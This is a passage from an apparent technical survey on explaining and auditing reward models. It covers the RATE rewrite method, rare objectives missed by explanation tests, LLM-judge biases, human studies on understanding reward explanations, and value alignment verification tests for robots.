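To test this, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those starting with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. The table shows the rewards for two of these reviews.

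| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Single-rewrite effect | RATE effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

For these two reviews, the naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which suggests that the reward model scores reviews much lower when they open with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate averages −1.0 and RATE's averages −0.05. In the full experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two moved further from zero.

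Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. Write the reward as A(w) + B(u), where u stands for the features that the rewriter may change by accident. For a response that starts with the attribute, the RATE comparison is

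[A(1) + B(u₂)] − [A(0) + B(u₁)]

where u₁ and u₂ come from the first and second rewrite. If both come from the same distribution, B(u₁) and B(u₂) have the same average and cancel, which leaves A(1) − A(0).

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may come mainly from naive measurement. However, *One Bias After Another* still finds a length bias in five more recent reward models, so developers should keep checking for it.

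### When the errors don't cancel

The direction of a rewrite matters when changing the attribute also changes the facts. In one published sentiment example, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to do. To make it negative, the rewriter changed "able" to "unable", which also made it false. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive claim. RATE therefore attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment. This is the largest effect among the ten examples published for that dataset, but much of it may be due to the response becoming false.

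The additivity assumption can fail too. Suppose a reward penalises flattery only in responses with a factual error, and the rewriter also corrects factual errors. Both texts that RATE compares are then free of errors, so RATE estimates no effect of flattery, even though flattery lowered the scores of the original responses.

People can check by reading whether a rewrite changed the intended attribute, but Reber and colleagues find reading less effective for spotting unwanted changes. They also check numerically whether rewriting twice restores the original distribution of rewards, as it should if the rewrites changed only the sentiment. It did not on a dataset of chatbot responses. Even a matching distribution would not prove that the rewrites changed only the sentiment, because the first rewrite could change "able" to "unable" and the second could change it back, restoring the score.

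RATE estimates averages, but its main idea could also improve the add-and-remove test for a single preference. After adding the question about types of wave, the rewriter could remove it again, and the researchers could compare those two rewrites. The odd question about the moon would probably be missing from both. Testing three reasons would then take twelve rewrites instead of six, but rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o.

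RATE also measures effects on the reward, not on a trained policy. A large effect on the reward may leave the best policy unchanged, as with potential shaping.

### A rare objective that the tests miss

An explanation can account for nearly all the variation in a reward and still omit an objective that will dominate training. Suppose the reward has a common part with variance 1, which the explanation describes perfectly. The reward also includes a bonus of 2, independent of the common part, for the 1% of responses that contain some feature, and the explanation omits this bonus.

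A bonus of size b on a share p of responses has variance b²p(1 − p), which here is

2² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396

The explanation accounts for 1.0 of the reward's total variance of 1.0396, or about 96%. Most people would call that excellent.

The omission is also hard to find with other tests. Only about 2% of random response pairs differ in whether they have the bonus, so predictions based on the common part will be right at least 98% of the time. An edit test only checks the properties that the explanation names. A sample of 50 response pairs (100 responses) has a 37% chance of containing no response with the bonus (0.99¹⁰⁰).

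Training is different because the policy can choose to earn the bonus. If training penalises moving away from the starting policy, with strength β as in direct preference optimization, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The common part cancels because it is independent of the bonus, so the share of responses with the bonus becomes

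0.01 exp(2/β) / (0.01 exp(2/β) + 0.99)

| Penalty strength β | Responses with the bonus after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

With a weak penalty, almost every response contains a feature that was too rare to notice before training. A real training run only approximates this policy, but at the start it would receive the bonus about once every hundred responses, which is often enough to learn from.

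Repeating the test on responses from a partly trained policy would help. When 36% of the responses have the bonus, its variance is about 0.92, and the same explanation accounts for only 52% of the total variance. Obj-Disco is partly protected because it uses responses from several checkpoints. However, *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* describes choosing prompts by their average unexplained reward, to avoid fitting isolated outliers. This suits a short general summary, but it makes a rare objective easier to miss until the policy has started to pursue it.

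Training a new policy on the list, as Model-Fit requires, can also expose the omission. If the common part is normally distributed with mean 0 and β is 0.25, the policy trained on the list earns an average of 4.02 and the one trained on the full reward earns 5.94, so Model-Fit is 68%.

### Planting an objective

In a planting test, researchers add an objective themselves, so they know part of the right answer. This is the only one of the four tests that directly shows whether a method misses objectives. It works best when code adds the objective to the score, as when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy raised the reward for responses with section headings.

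Planting an objective through training data is less reliable. If researchers train a reward model on comparisons in which the response with headings always wins, the model may learn to reward line breaks instead, since every heading comes with one. The test would then accept the false explanation "favours headings" and reject the true one, "favours line breaks".

Researchers also need to test explainers on properties that have no effect on the reward. In the film-review experiment, opening vowels had no effect, but the naive method found one. Without such cases, an explainer could score well by always listing familiar biases such as length and headings.

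Finding a planted objective is evidence that a method can work, but the method's explanation of another reward could be unfaithful. A method that finds a strong preference for headings may still miss a bonus that applies to only 1% of responses, so researchers who worry about rare objectives should plant rare ones.

### Language models that check language models

In these tests, one language model often proposes the explanation, another edits the responses, and a third judges whether the edits changed only the intended feature. If the models make the same mistake, they can agree and still be wrong. In the cattle example, the explainer gave directness as the reason, and the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to make the response more direct. A judge that interpreted directness the same way would have accepted the edit, and none of the three would have flagged that it also made the response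 clearer about the facts.

In the published checks of RewardExplainer, GPT-5-mini rewrote the responses and then rated the quality of its own rewrites. GPT-4.1-mini, from the same developer, gave a second rating. Targeted edits averaged between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10 and random edits between 1.8 and 4.2, so the judges could clearly tell them apart. But in all three examples published from this check, the edit that adds the behaviour also makes an unwanted change, so a high rating is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

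Language models also make systematic errors as judges. Pan and colleagues list a preference for their own outputs and sensitivity to the order of the responses. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, searched for less familiar errors in five steps:

1. A large language model, the teacher, rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to add a known bias, such as extra length, while trying to keep the answer itself the same.
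2. The judge under study picks an answer and explains its choice.
3. When it picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its faulty reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations and names further biases that might be responsible.
5. The researchers keep a bias if adding it to wrong answers raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a test whose questions have objectively correct answers.

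Each of the seven judges tested, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, showed between 14 and 48 biases, including overvaluing unusual information and favouring answers that match a source text exactly. Adding the biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the same test was used to select the biases and to measure them, and any rise in the error rate was enough for a bias to be included. Lai, Ou and colleagues also built a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five powerful models did no better than chance. They designed it to be difficult, so its error rates aren't typical, but it shows that even strong judges can fail when a wrong answer has the right style.

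The add-and-remove test rescores each edit with the target reward, so an explanation gains nothing from being persuasive. This is the strongest protection available because the score doesn't depend on a language model's opinion about what the reward does. However, rescoring doesn't show whether the edit changed only the stated property, and a language model usually still decides that.

Using several models helps with errors that they don't share. If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

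ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.5, two judges reduce the variance to 0.75, but adding more judges can never reduce it below 0.5. Models from different developers, trained on different data, should have a lower ρ than two models from the same family, though much of their training text still overlaps.

Human checks can catch errors that the models share. If a person inspects 100 random edits and finds no unwanted changes, the true rate is probably below 3%, assuming that the person would notice one. A check of this size is practical, and readers would learn more from it than from another automatic rating. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate the example responses that accompany each objective, and participants judged that Obj-Disco's examples reflected the objectives better than the alternatives did. This is evidence that the examples match the objectives, but it doesn't show that the objectives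 match the reward.

Some properties don't require a judge. A short program can count words, headings or triple spaces and confirm that an edit changed only one of them.

### Several descriptions of one reward

Two explanations can pass the same tests and still predict different rewards for the next response. Suppose the car's reward is hd, which is 1 for stopping only when people and dogs are both on the road, and the explainer has scores only for empty roads and for roads with both. Four explanations then fit those scores perfectly: stopping earns 1 for people, for dogs, for either, or only for both together.

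In general, n yes-or-no features have 2ⁿ combinations. If the tests cover m of them, the number of rules that fit every result and give each combination a high or low score is

2^(2ⁿ − m)

The car example has two features, which make four combinations. The tests cover two of them, so 2², or 4, rules fit the tests. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 combinations, and even a million tests would leave 48,576 on which the rules could differ. Most of those rules would be very complicated, so a preference for simple explanations removes nearly all of them. But it also favors "stops for people" and "stops for dogs" over the correct answer, because both are simpler.

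This ambiguity is easier to resolve than the one in the original training data because the reward function already exists and can score the missing cases. A score of 0 for a stray dog rules out "dogs" and "either", and a score of 0 for a person alone rules out "people".

The same problem arises with text. For the two answers about purple, RewardExplainer also gave "concise, direct wording" and "a cleaner, more organized format" as reasons, and both passed the two-way test. Both may be true, or they may describe the same cause. They imply different rankings of a short, unformatted sentence and a long, neatly organised list, so scoring that pair would give better evidence than scoring many more pairs in which the concise answer is also the organised one. Such reasons are rarely paraphrases of each other. When He and colleagues compared the reasons given for the same response pair, only 0.9%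 of the comparisons reached their threshold for close similarity in meaning.

Training makes the choice between such descriptions more important. Pan and colleagues point out that training moves the policy towards responses on which the reward model has to extrapolate. An explanation tested on ordinary responses has to be extrapolated too. If the reward depends on format, the policy may learn to put lists and headings everywhere, while a developer who had accepted "concise wording" as the explanation would expect the opposite. Developers should therefore look for responses on which the remaining explanations disagree, score those responses, and repeat the search as the policy changes.

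## Whether people understand reward explanations

People can misunderstand an accurate explanation of a reward function. Researchers test understanding by asking people to use the explanation to rank the reward's features or predict which options it scores higher, for example, and people can do well on one task and badly on another. The most developed experiments used numbers and pictures to explain simple rewards, so their results apply only partly to natural-language explanations of large reward models.

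### Measures of understanding

In 2021, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT proposed a framework for comparing reward explanations. It covers the types of information an explanation can give, several ways to test whether people understand the reward, and four ways a setting can be complex. They reasoned that someone who can see the gaps in a robot's learned reward can teach the robot more efficiently.

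Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, connect understanding to situation awareness, an idea from human-factors research. Situation awareness has three levels, which are perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The self-driving car with reward hd, for example, earns 1 for stopping only when a human and a dog are both in the road. A reader who can repeat that rule has reached the first level. A reader at the second level realises that stopping for a dog alone earns nothing, and a reader at the third predicts that the car may not brake for a stray dog.

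In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's. An experiment with human participants showed that the measures fall into two groups. One group measures how well the person knows the reward's features and weights (feature alignment), and the other measures how well they know what behaviour the reward favours (policy alignment).

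Feature ranking belongs to the first group. People put the features in order of importance, and the researchers break the order into pairwise comparisons. If W_H is the set of comparisons in the person's ranking and W_GT the set in the true one, the score is the number they share divided by the number in either:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

Suppose a robot's reward gives most weight to avoiding people, then to avoiding laptops, then to speed. A reader who swaps the last two gets two of the three pairwise comparisons right. The correct ranking and the reader's ranking contain four distinct comparisons between them and share two, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The score depends only on order, so if the weights were 10, 2 and 1, a reader could score 1 without realising that avoiding people outweighs the other two combined.

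Best demonstration belongs to the second group. People choose the behaviour they think the reward favours most, and the researchers score it with the true reward. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a course of behaviour ξ, with ξ* the best possible, ξ⁻ the worst and ξᴴ the person's choice, then

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

If the best route earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the person's earns 5, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. This measure can miss a serious misunderstanding. One reader may understand hd while another thinks the car is rewarded for stopping for either a person or a dog. If the test contains only empty roads and people walking dogs, both readers will choose the same behaviour and score 1.

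A low score on either measure could also mean either that the reader misread a true explanation or that they correctly read a false one. Someone who is told "the car is rewarded for stopping for dogs" and predicts a reward for stopping for a stray has understood the sentence, even if the reward function gives none. Researchers could separate the two causes by scoring each answer against both the reward and the explanation.

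Most of these studies also measure mental workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index. In this questionnaire, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Workload matters because people given too much information may take in only part of it, or none.

### More features, more effort

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanation types, using rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well.

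Giving people direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity. For a weighted sum, that would mean stating the features and their weights. But participants given full or nearly full information also had a higher workload. The best indirect approach was abstraction, which groups related features so that people have less to keep in mind. For the more complex rewards, participants given abstractions had a lower workload and gave better ratings.

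These results support a short list of stated objectives over a long one, but they don't show that describing a reward in words is better than giving numbers. For a reward with four features, a table of weights gives people the information directly and would be hard to improve on. A large reward model has no such table, so people can only get an abstraction of it. Sanneman's thesis adds that the abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user. Its experiments also varied how many tasks people did at once, which is realistic for someone supervising a robot while reading about its reward.

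### Trading detail against workload

The 2022 study used abstractions that the researchers made by hand. Sanneman and colleagues later generated them automatically with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. Let X be the features of a situation, Y its reward and Z the group to which the explanation assigns it. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

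I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

where I(Y; Z) is the number of bits of information that the group gives about the reward, and I(X; Z), the complexity, is the number of bits it gives about the original features. A larger β leads to fewer, coarser groups. Sanneman and colleagues measured what a grouping loses by its distortion, the average squared error when one predicts each reward from its group.

A made-up example with four equally likely squares, worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, shows how the two quantities differ.

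| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.82 |
| Each square separate | 2 bits | 0 |

The second and third groupings are equally complex, but the reader learns nothing useful from the third. Going from two sensible groups to four doubles the complexity but barely reduces the error.

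The researchers included groupings made for the wrong purpose, such as vertical strips in a grid where the reward depended on distance from one square, so that they could vary complexity and distortion separately. Participants saw the groups as heat maps with one to eight regions. In one experiment, 51 people looked for the most rewarding route across a five-by-five grid. In the other, 47 collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. After exclusions, each analysis covered 45 people. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship.

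| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, falls with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, changes smoothly | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, changes in steps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

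The link between distortion and feature ranking is the firmest result, though some of it is expected, since a person who reads a misleading map correctly will rank the features wrongly. The link between distortion and workload is weaker. It became significant in both experiments only when the researchers combined the two rewards and accounted for some people reporting more workload than others.

The weak best-demonstration results for colours have two likely causes. Some people found the best path by luck, even with an uninformative map. The heat map was also separate from the grid where people chose a path, so they had to apply the information from one to the other. In the first experiment, the map covered the same grid as the task. A sentence about a reward model always requires this extra step, because the reader has to work out what "favours specific advice" means for the two responses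 they are comparing. People may therefore find it easier to repeat a stated objective than to use it.

### Words, pictures and numbers

Studies comparing explanation formats give no clear reason to expect sentences to work best. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people study an agent that played a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps showing what the agent attended to, bars showing how much reward of each type it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. A sentence that combined the two kinds of information might also help, but the experiment did not test verbal explanations.

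*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared natural-language explanations with decision trees, counterfactuals, similar past cases and no explanation, in tasks where people worked with an agent. It reports benefits of counterfactual explanations and shortcomings of confidence scores. A counterfactual can also be written as a sentence, so this result may reflect the content of the explanations more than their format. For example, "If the person left, stopping for the dog would earn nothing" is both verbal and counterfactual, and it answers the question the car's tester needs to ask.

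People's preferences may also be a poor guide to what they understand. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared two ways of telling an agent what to do. A goal was a set of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward function assigned numbers to combinations of facts and actions. In the prediction task, people without AI expertise judged whether a goal or reward function would produce a given course of behaviour. They interpreted reward functions about as accurately as goals, although the researchers had expected them to do better with goals. They still overwhelmingly preferred goals.

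Rani and colleagues call their study preliminary, and its reward functions were small and written out in full rather than inferred from a network. But the result is a reason not to judge explanations by asking readers which ones they like. It also suggests that a developer with a simple reward should consider showing people the numbers before using a language model to describe them.

### Fluency and trust

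Readers can't rely on fluency as a sign that an explanation is accurate. Kim and colleagues' least faithful explanations of a game-playing agent were also among the most fluent. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether fluent explanations would persuade people.

Suppose that they would, and that a fluent style raises trust in true and false explanations equally. In this invented case, readers accept 60% of true explanations and 30% of false ones when the style is plain, and 80% and 50% when it is fluent. The gap is 30 percentage points in both styles, so fluency doesn't make readers better at telling true from false. The table shows how often they decide correctly, by accepting a true explanation or rejecting a false one.

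| Share of explanations that are true | Correct decisions, plain style | Correct decisions, fluent style |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The same increase in trust helps people when most explanations are true and harms them when most are false. An experiment on fluency would therefore find a benefit if it used only true explanations and a harm if it used only false ones. In the best explainer that He and colleagues trained, 48% of the reasons passed the add-and-remove test. If all the reasons that failed were false, that would be close to the middle row, where extra trust gains nothing. Testing the reasons and discarding those that fail would help readers more than improving the prose.

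To measure whether people understand reward explanations, researchers need to mix true and false explanations and record what people do as well as how much they say they trust the explainer. Asking for a confidence rating with each prediction would also help, because a reader who is 90% sure of predictions that are right 60% of the time is worse off than one who knows they are guessing.

### People and Obj-Disco's objectives

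In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen and colleagues ran three studies with people to accompany Obj-Disco, a method that describes a reward model as a weighted list of stated objectives. They recruited participants for all three through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first study, 20 participants saw four prompts, each with the policy's responses from successive stages of training. They then picked which of four objectives best described how the responses changed. One was the real objective, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the other three as distractors after reading the same responses. When Obj-Disco chose the examples, participants were right 39.9% of the time. With randomly chosen examples, they were right 25.5% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

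To correct these figures for guessing, suppose a participant recognises the objective in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4. The 39.9% accuracy with Obj-Disco's examples gives k = 0.20, while random examples give k below 0.01. Obj-Disco's examples were clearly better than random ones, but most of the time participants could not tell what the examples were meant to illustrate.

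Two features of the study may partly explain the low score. A distractor written from the same responses may also describe them accurately. If a policy's answers became longer and more detailed, "increases length" and "increases detail" would both fit. Participants also saw only four examples, while Obj-Disco normally selects eight. However, the comparison with chance is less certain than its p-value of below 0.001 suggests, because the test treats the roughly 200 judgements for each method as independent, although they came from only 20 people.

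More importantly, participants in this study inferred a description from examples. Obj-Disco users start with the description and have to work out which responses it covers, so the study doesn't test how well people understand the description.

In the second study, sixteen participants saw a response from the policy trained on the original reward, then chose the most similar of four other responses. They chose the response from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the policy trained on the zero-shot list, 20.6% for the untrained model, and 16.7% for the policy trained on randomly picked objectives that had passed the validity checks. This is evidence that training on Obj-Disco's list reproduces more of the original behaviour than training on the other lists does, although participants chose a different response almost two-thirds of the time. Participants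 saw no explanations, so the study did not test whether people understand the list.

The third study, which appears only in the appendix, comes closest to testing the wording. Fifteen participants received an objective, a scoring guide and some example scores, and then scored responses themselves. Over 400 judgements, the correlation between their scores and the LLM judge's was 0.497, so the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's. Chen and colleagues conclude that their automatic check, which uses language models in place of people, partially captures whether an objective is interpretable. That seems fair, but a correlation can't show whether people scored consistently lower than the judge, say by two points. Participants also had the scoring guide and examples, so they may have understood the objective better than someone who reads only the phrase.

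None of these experiments directly tested understanding by having people read a verbal account of a learned reward and predict its scores for new responses. Among robot studies, Merker and colleagues' comes closest. People who read a sentence naming the features that a real robot arm was uncertain about gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance or watched the robot move. This shows that people can act on such a sentence, but the sentence described a gap in the learned reward rather than the behaviour it rewards.

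*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* has already used the prediction task, with a neural network in place of a person. It also suggests a calibration phase, which would try different mixes of criteria for selecting explanations and keep the mix from which a particular user learns the most. Researchers could run both with people. As in any prediction test, they would need some cases in which common sense gives the wrong answer.

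### What "safe" leaves open

Vague words may explain part of the gap between people and the LLM judge. Suppose an explainer reports that a reward model "favours safe answers about medicines". A user asks whether they can take two painkillers together. Response A declines to answer and recommends asking a pharmacist. Response B explains which combinations are dangerous and when to ask a pharmacist. Response C says yes without any warning.

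Most readers would expect C to score lowest, but they could easily disagree about A and B. A can't contain bad advice, but a user who gets no answer may guess, so B could be safer in practice. A developer who worries that the reward model encourages needless refusals wants to know which of the two scores higher, and can't learn this from the word "safe". "Helpful" would be similarly ambiguous, because one reader may take it to mean doing whatever the user asks and another may take it to mean serving the user's interests.

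*SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that such disagreements are also common in the data and the models. The researchers found that principles frequently conflict and that annotators often override the written rules. They also found large gaps in how human annotators, reward models and language models apply the same stated principles. A reward model and its reader may therefore both "favour safety" and still rank A and B differently.

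An explainer can narrow the word in several ways. The details here are invented:

- An example: "B scores 4.1 and A scores 1.3." This settles the comparison that the word left open, though only for this pair.
- A threshold: "An answer scores higher once it names at least one dangerous combination." This tells the reader what to look for in a new answer.
- An exception: "If the user may have taken an overdose, the highest score goes to an answer that sends them straight to emergency services." This prevents the reader from applying the general rule where it fails.

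Each addition also makes the explanation easier to test. Almost any result is compatible with "favours safe answers", but adding a dangerous combination to A and rescoring it could show that the threshold is wrong. But a threshold can suggest more precision than the reward has. If the score rises a little with each combination named, "at least one" is misleading, and "the more, the better" would be shorter and more accurate.

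Obj-Disco's judge has much of this detail in its scoring guide and examples, which a language model writes if they don't exist. Each objective's weight therefore applies to the phrase as the guide defines it. A reader who sees only "enhance specificity and clarity" could apply a different standard, so developers should publish the guide and examples with the list.

Adding exceptions to an explanation gives people more to remember. A list of five objectives with three exceptions each has twenty items. The exceptions most worth including are those that readers would otherwise guess wrong. For the self-driving car, "stopping for leaves earns nothing" adds little, because few people would expect otherwise. "A dog alone makes no difference" is just as short but corrects a mistake that most readers would make.

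## Using language to check and correct alignment

Someone who understands what a reward function favours still has to compare it with what they want. They can do this informally, by reading a list of stated objectives and objecting to anything that looks wrong. A more careful alignment check has five steps:

1. People write down what they intend, including any exceptions.
2. An explainer writes down what the target reward favours and penalises.
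3. Testers compare the two lists and turn each difference into a test case, such as two responses to the same prompt. People choose the response they want before they see any scores.
4. The target reward scores both responses. The test fails if the unwanted response scores higher.
5. Developers correct the reward, usually by training it on more comparisons, and repeat the check.

REVEALE, which corrects a reward through a tester's feedback on attributions, follows a similar loop with numbers in place of sentences.

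### A tutor that gives away the answers

In this invented example, teachers want a homework tutor to give hints, and to give the full solution only after a pupil has tried twice. The explainer writes that the tutor's reward model "favours complete worked solutions" and "favours praising the pupil". Each difference between this description and the teachers' request suggests a test. The description favours full solutions without mentioning whether the pupil has tried, and it includes praise, which the teachers didn't mention.

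| Situation | Wanted response | Other response | Original scores | Scores after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | Hint | Full solution | 2.1 and 3.4: fail | 3.0 and 2.2: pass |
| Two failed attempts | Full solution | Hint | 3.5 and 2.0: pass | 2.3 and 2.9: fail |
| No attempt yet | Correct hint without praise | Wrong hint with praise | 2.1 and 1.7: pass | 3.0 and 3.3: fail |

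To correct the reward model, the developers trained it on comparisons in which the pupil had not yet tried the problem and a hint was preferred to a full solution. This fixed the first row but broke the other two. Hints now receive a higher reward even when the pupil is stuck. The preferred hints also contained praise, so the model learned to score praise above correctness. Developers who repeated only the failed test would have thought the correction had worked.

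Both lists can also miss the same thing. Neither the teachers nor the explainer would probably mention triple spaces, for example, so some tests should come from random prompts or from a search for biases like the one Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran.

### Which comparisons certify a reward

Under strong assumptions, a small number of tests can prove that an agent is aligned. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. Let V\*(s) be the best expected return from state s under the person's reward R, and let V^π(s) be the return of the robot's policy π under the same reward. The policy is ε-value aligned if

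V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if ε is 0. The robot's own reward R′ doesn't have to equal R. It is enough that every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R.

The proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under R′. It also assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, R = w·φ and R′ = w′·φ. Take any state s, an action a that is optimal for the person, and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the person's optimal policy. The robot is exactly aligned if

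w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such s, a and b. Each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a boundary. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and a program can remove them to leave a short test.

A tester can find out whether w′ satisfies the inequalities in four ways:

- Ask for the weights, which takes one query.
- Ask for the reward in selected states. With k features, this takes at most k queries, because the tester can solve for the weights.
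- Ask for the robot's estimates of future return. This takes at most k(m + 1) queries, where m is the largest number of states that can follow an action.
- Ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers, using pairs whose answers together imply the inequalities.

In one example, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching a green square and loses 1 for each white square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two comparisons are enough to certify that a robot is aligned, provided it meets the assumptions. The robot must prefer reaching the green square to crossing more white squares, and prefer white squares to water.

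To illustrate the calculation, suppose the self-driving car meets one road at a time and either stops or drives on, and that its choice doesn't affect which road comes next. Driving on earns 0. People want stopping to earn h + d − hd − 0.1, where h and d again indicate whether a human and a dog are in the road, and 0.1 is the penalty for delay. The learned weights for h, d, hd and delay are w₁ to w₄.

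| Road | People want the car to | Condition on the learned weights | Reward for stopping under hd − 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Drive on | w₄ < 0 | −0.1: pass |
| Human alone | Stop | w₁ + w₄ > 0 | −0.1: fail |
| Dog alone | Stop | w₂ + w₄ > 0 | −0.1: fail |
| Human with dog | Stop | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ > 0 | 0.9: pass |

Any weights that pass all four comparisons make the car behave as people want on these roads. The misleading training data contained only the first and last rows, which the wrong reward also passes.

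The proof depends on the tester and the reward network sharing the same features. If the network responds to something missing from the tester's list, such as a leaf in the road, the four comparisons can't verify that response. Brown and colleagues answer that features can be arbitrarily complex, and that a robot that can't explain a person's behaviour can ask about a missing feature. They also expect the tests to be useful when the features match only approximately, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

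The tester also needs to know the person's reward. When people can't write it down, a program can estimate it from their choices and build the test from the estimate. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions out of 100. A pilot study using real people's choices produced a test that was 72% accurate, so this version is better suited to screening robots than to certifying that they are aligned.

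Watching what a robot does can't prove exact alignment, because the robot might take a different action the next time it reaches the same state. This is another reason to test the reward as well as the policy. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use two specially built environments to verify a rational agent's alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, but only if the tester sees the agent's entire optimal policy in both.

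### Why a matching description is not enough

Suppose the explainer writes, "The reward favours stopping for people, favours stopping for dogs and penalises delay." People want all three, so the description matches their intentions. But it is true of both the correct weights (1, 1, −1, −0.1) and the weights (1, 1, −1, −1.2). With the second set, stopping for a person gives a reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the car never stops for anyone.

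The conditions in the table depend on sums of weights, while the sentence gives only the sign of each weight. An explainer could include the sizes, but someone would then have to check the sums, which is the same work as running the four comparisons.

Nobody has a complete list of features for a large reward model, so comparisons can't certify its alignment either. Passing them is evidence only about the cases tested and similar ones.

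Language is more useful for choosing what to compare. An explanation such as "The reward favours stopping for people walking dogs" should lead a tester to ask about a person alone and a dog alone. Explanations can also suggest features to add to the list, as language abstractions do for robots.

### Helping people say what they intend

The procedure starts with people's intentions, but people often work out what they want only when they see examples. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a dialogue around this problem:

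1. The user names a value, such as respect. The program groups recorded behaviours by similarity and shows a typical one from each group. The user explains whether it is respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others. The user responds to both and can go back to revise earlier answers.
3. The language model reads the whole conversation and judges new behaviours. The program finds the one it is least sure about and asks the user to explain that one too.

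The language model then serves as the user's personal reward function. For each behaviour, it assigns probability p₁ to "respectful" and p₀ to "disrespectful". The reward is 1 if p₁ is higher than p₀, and 0 otherwise. The model's uncertainty is 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1.

Blair and colleagues tested the system, which used GPT-3.5, with 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether an agent that gathered apples among other agents' orchards was respectful. Nine chose what an autonomous vehicle should do when every option might harm someone. Each person then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the reward functions.

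| How the reward function learned | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Simple network, 30 labels from that person | 59% | 79% |
| Simple network, 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

The version with the dialogue did better than the version without it in both studies, although the evidence from nine people is weak (p = 0.05). Part of the gain may come from several participants changing their definition of respect during the dialogue and labelling the test cases afterwards. The version without the dialogue had no record of these changes.

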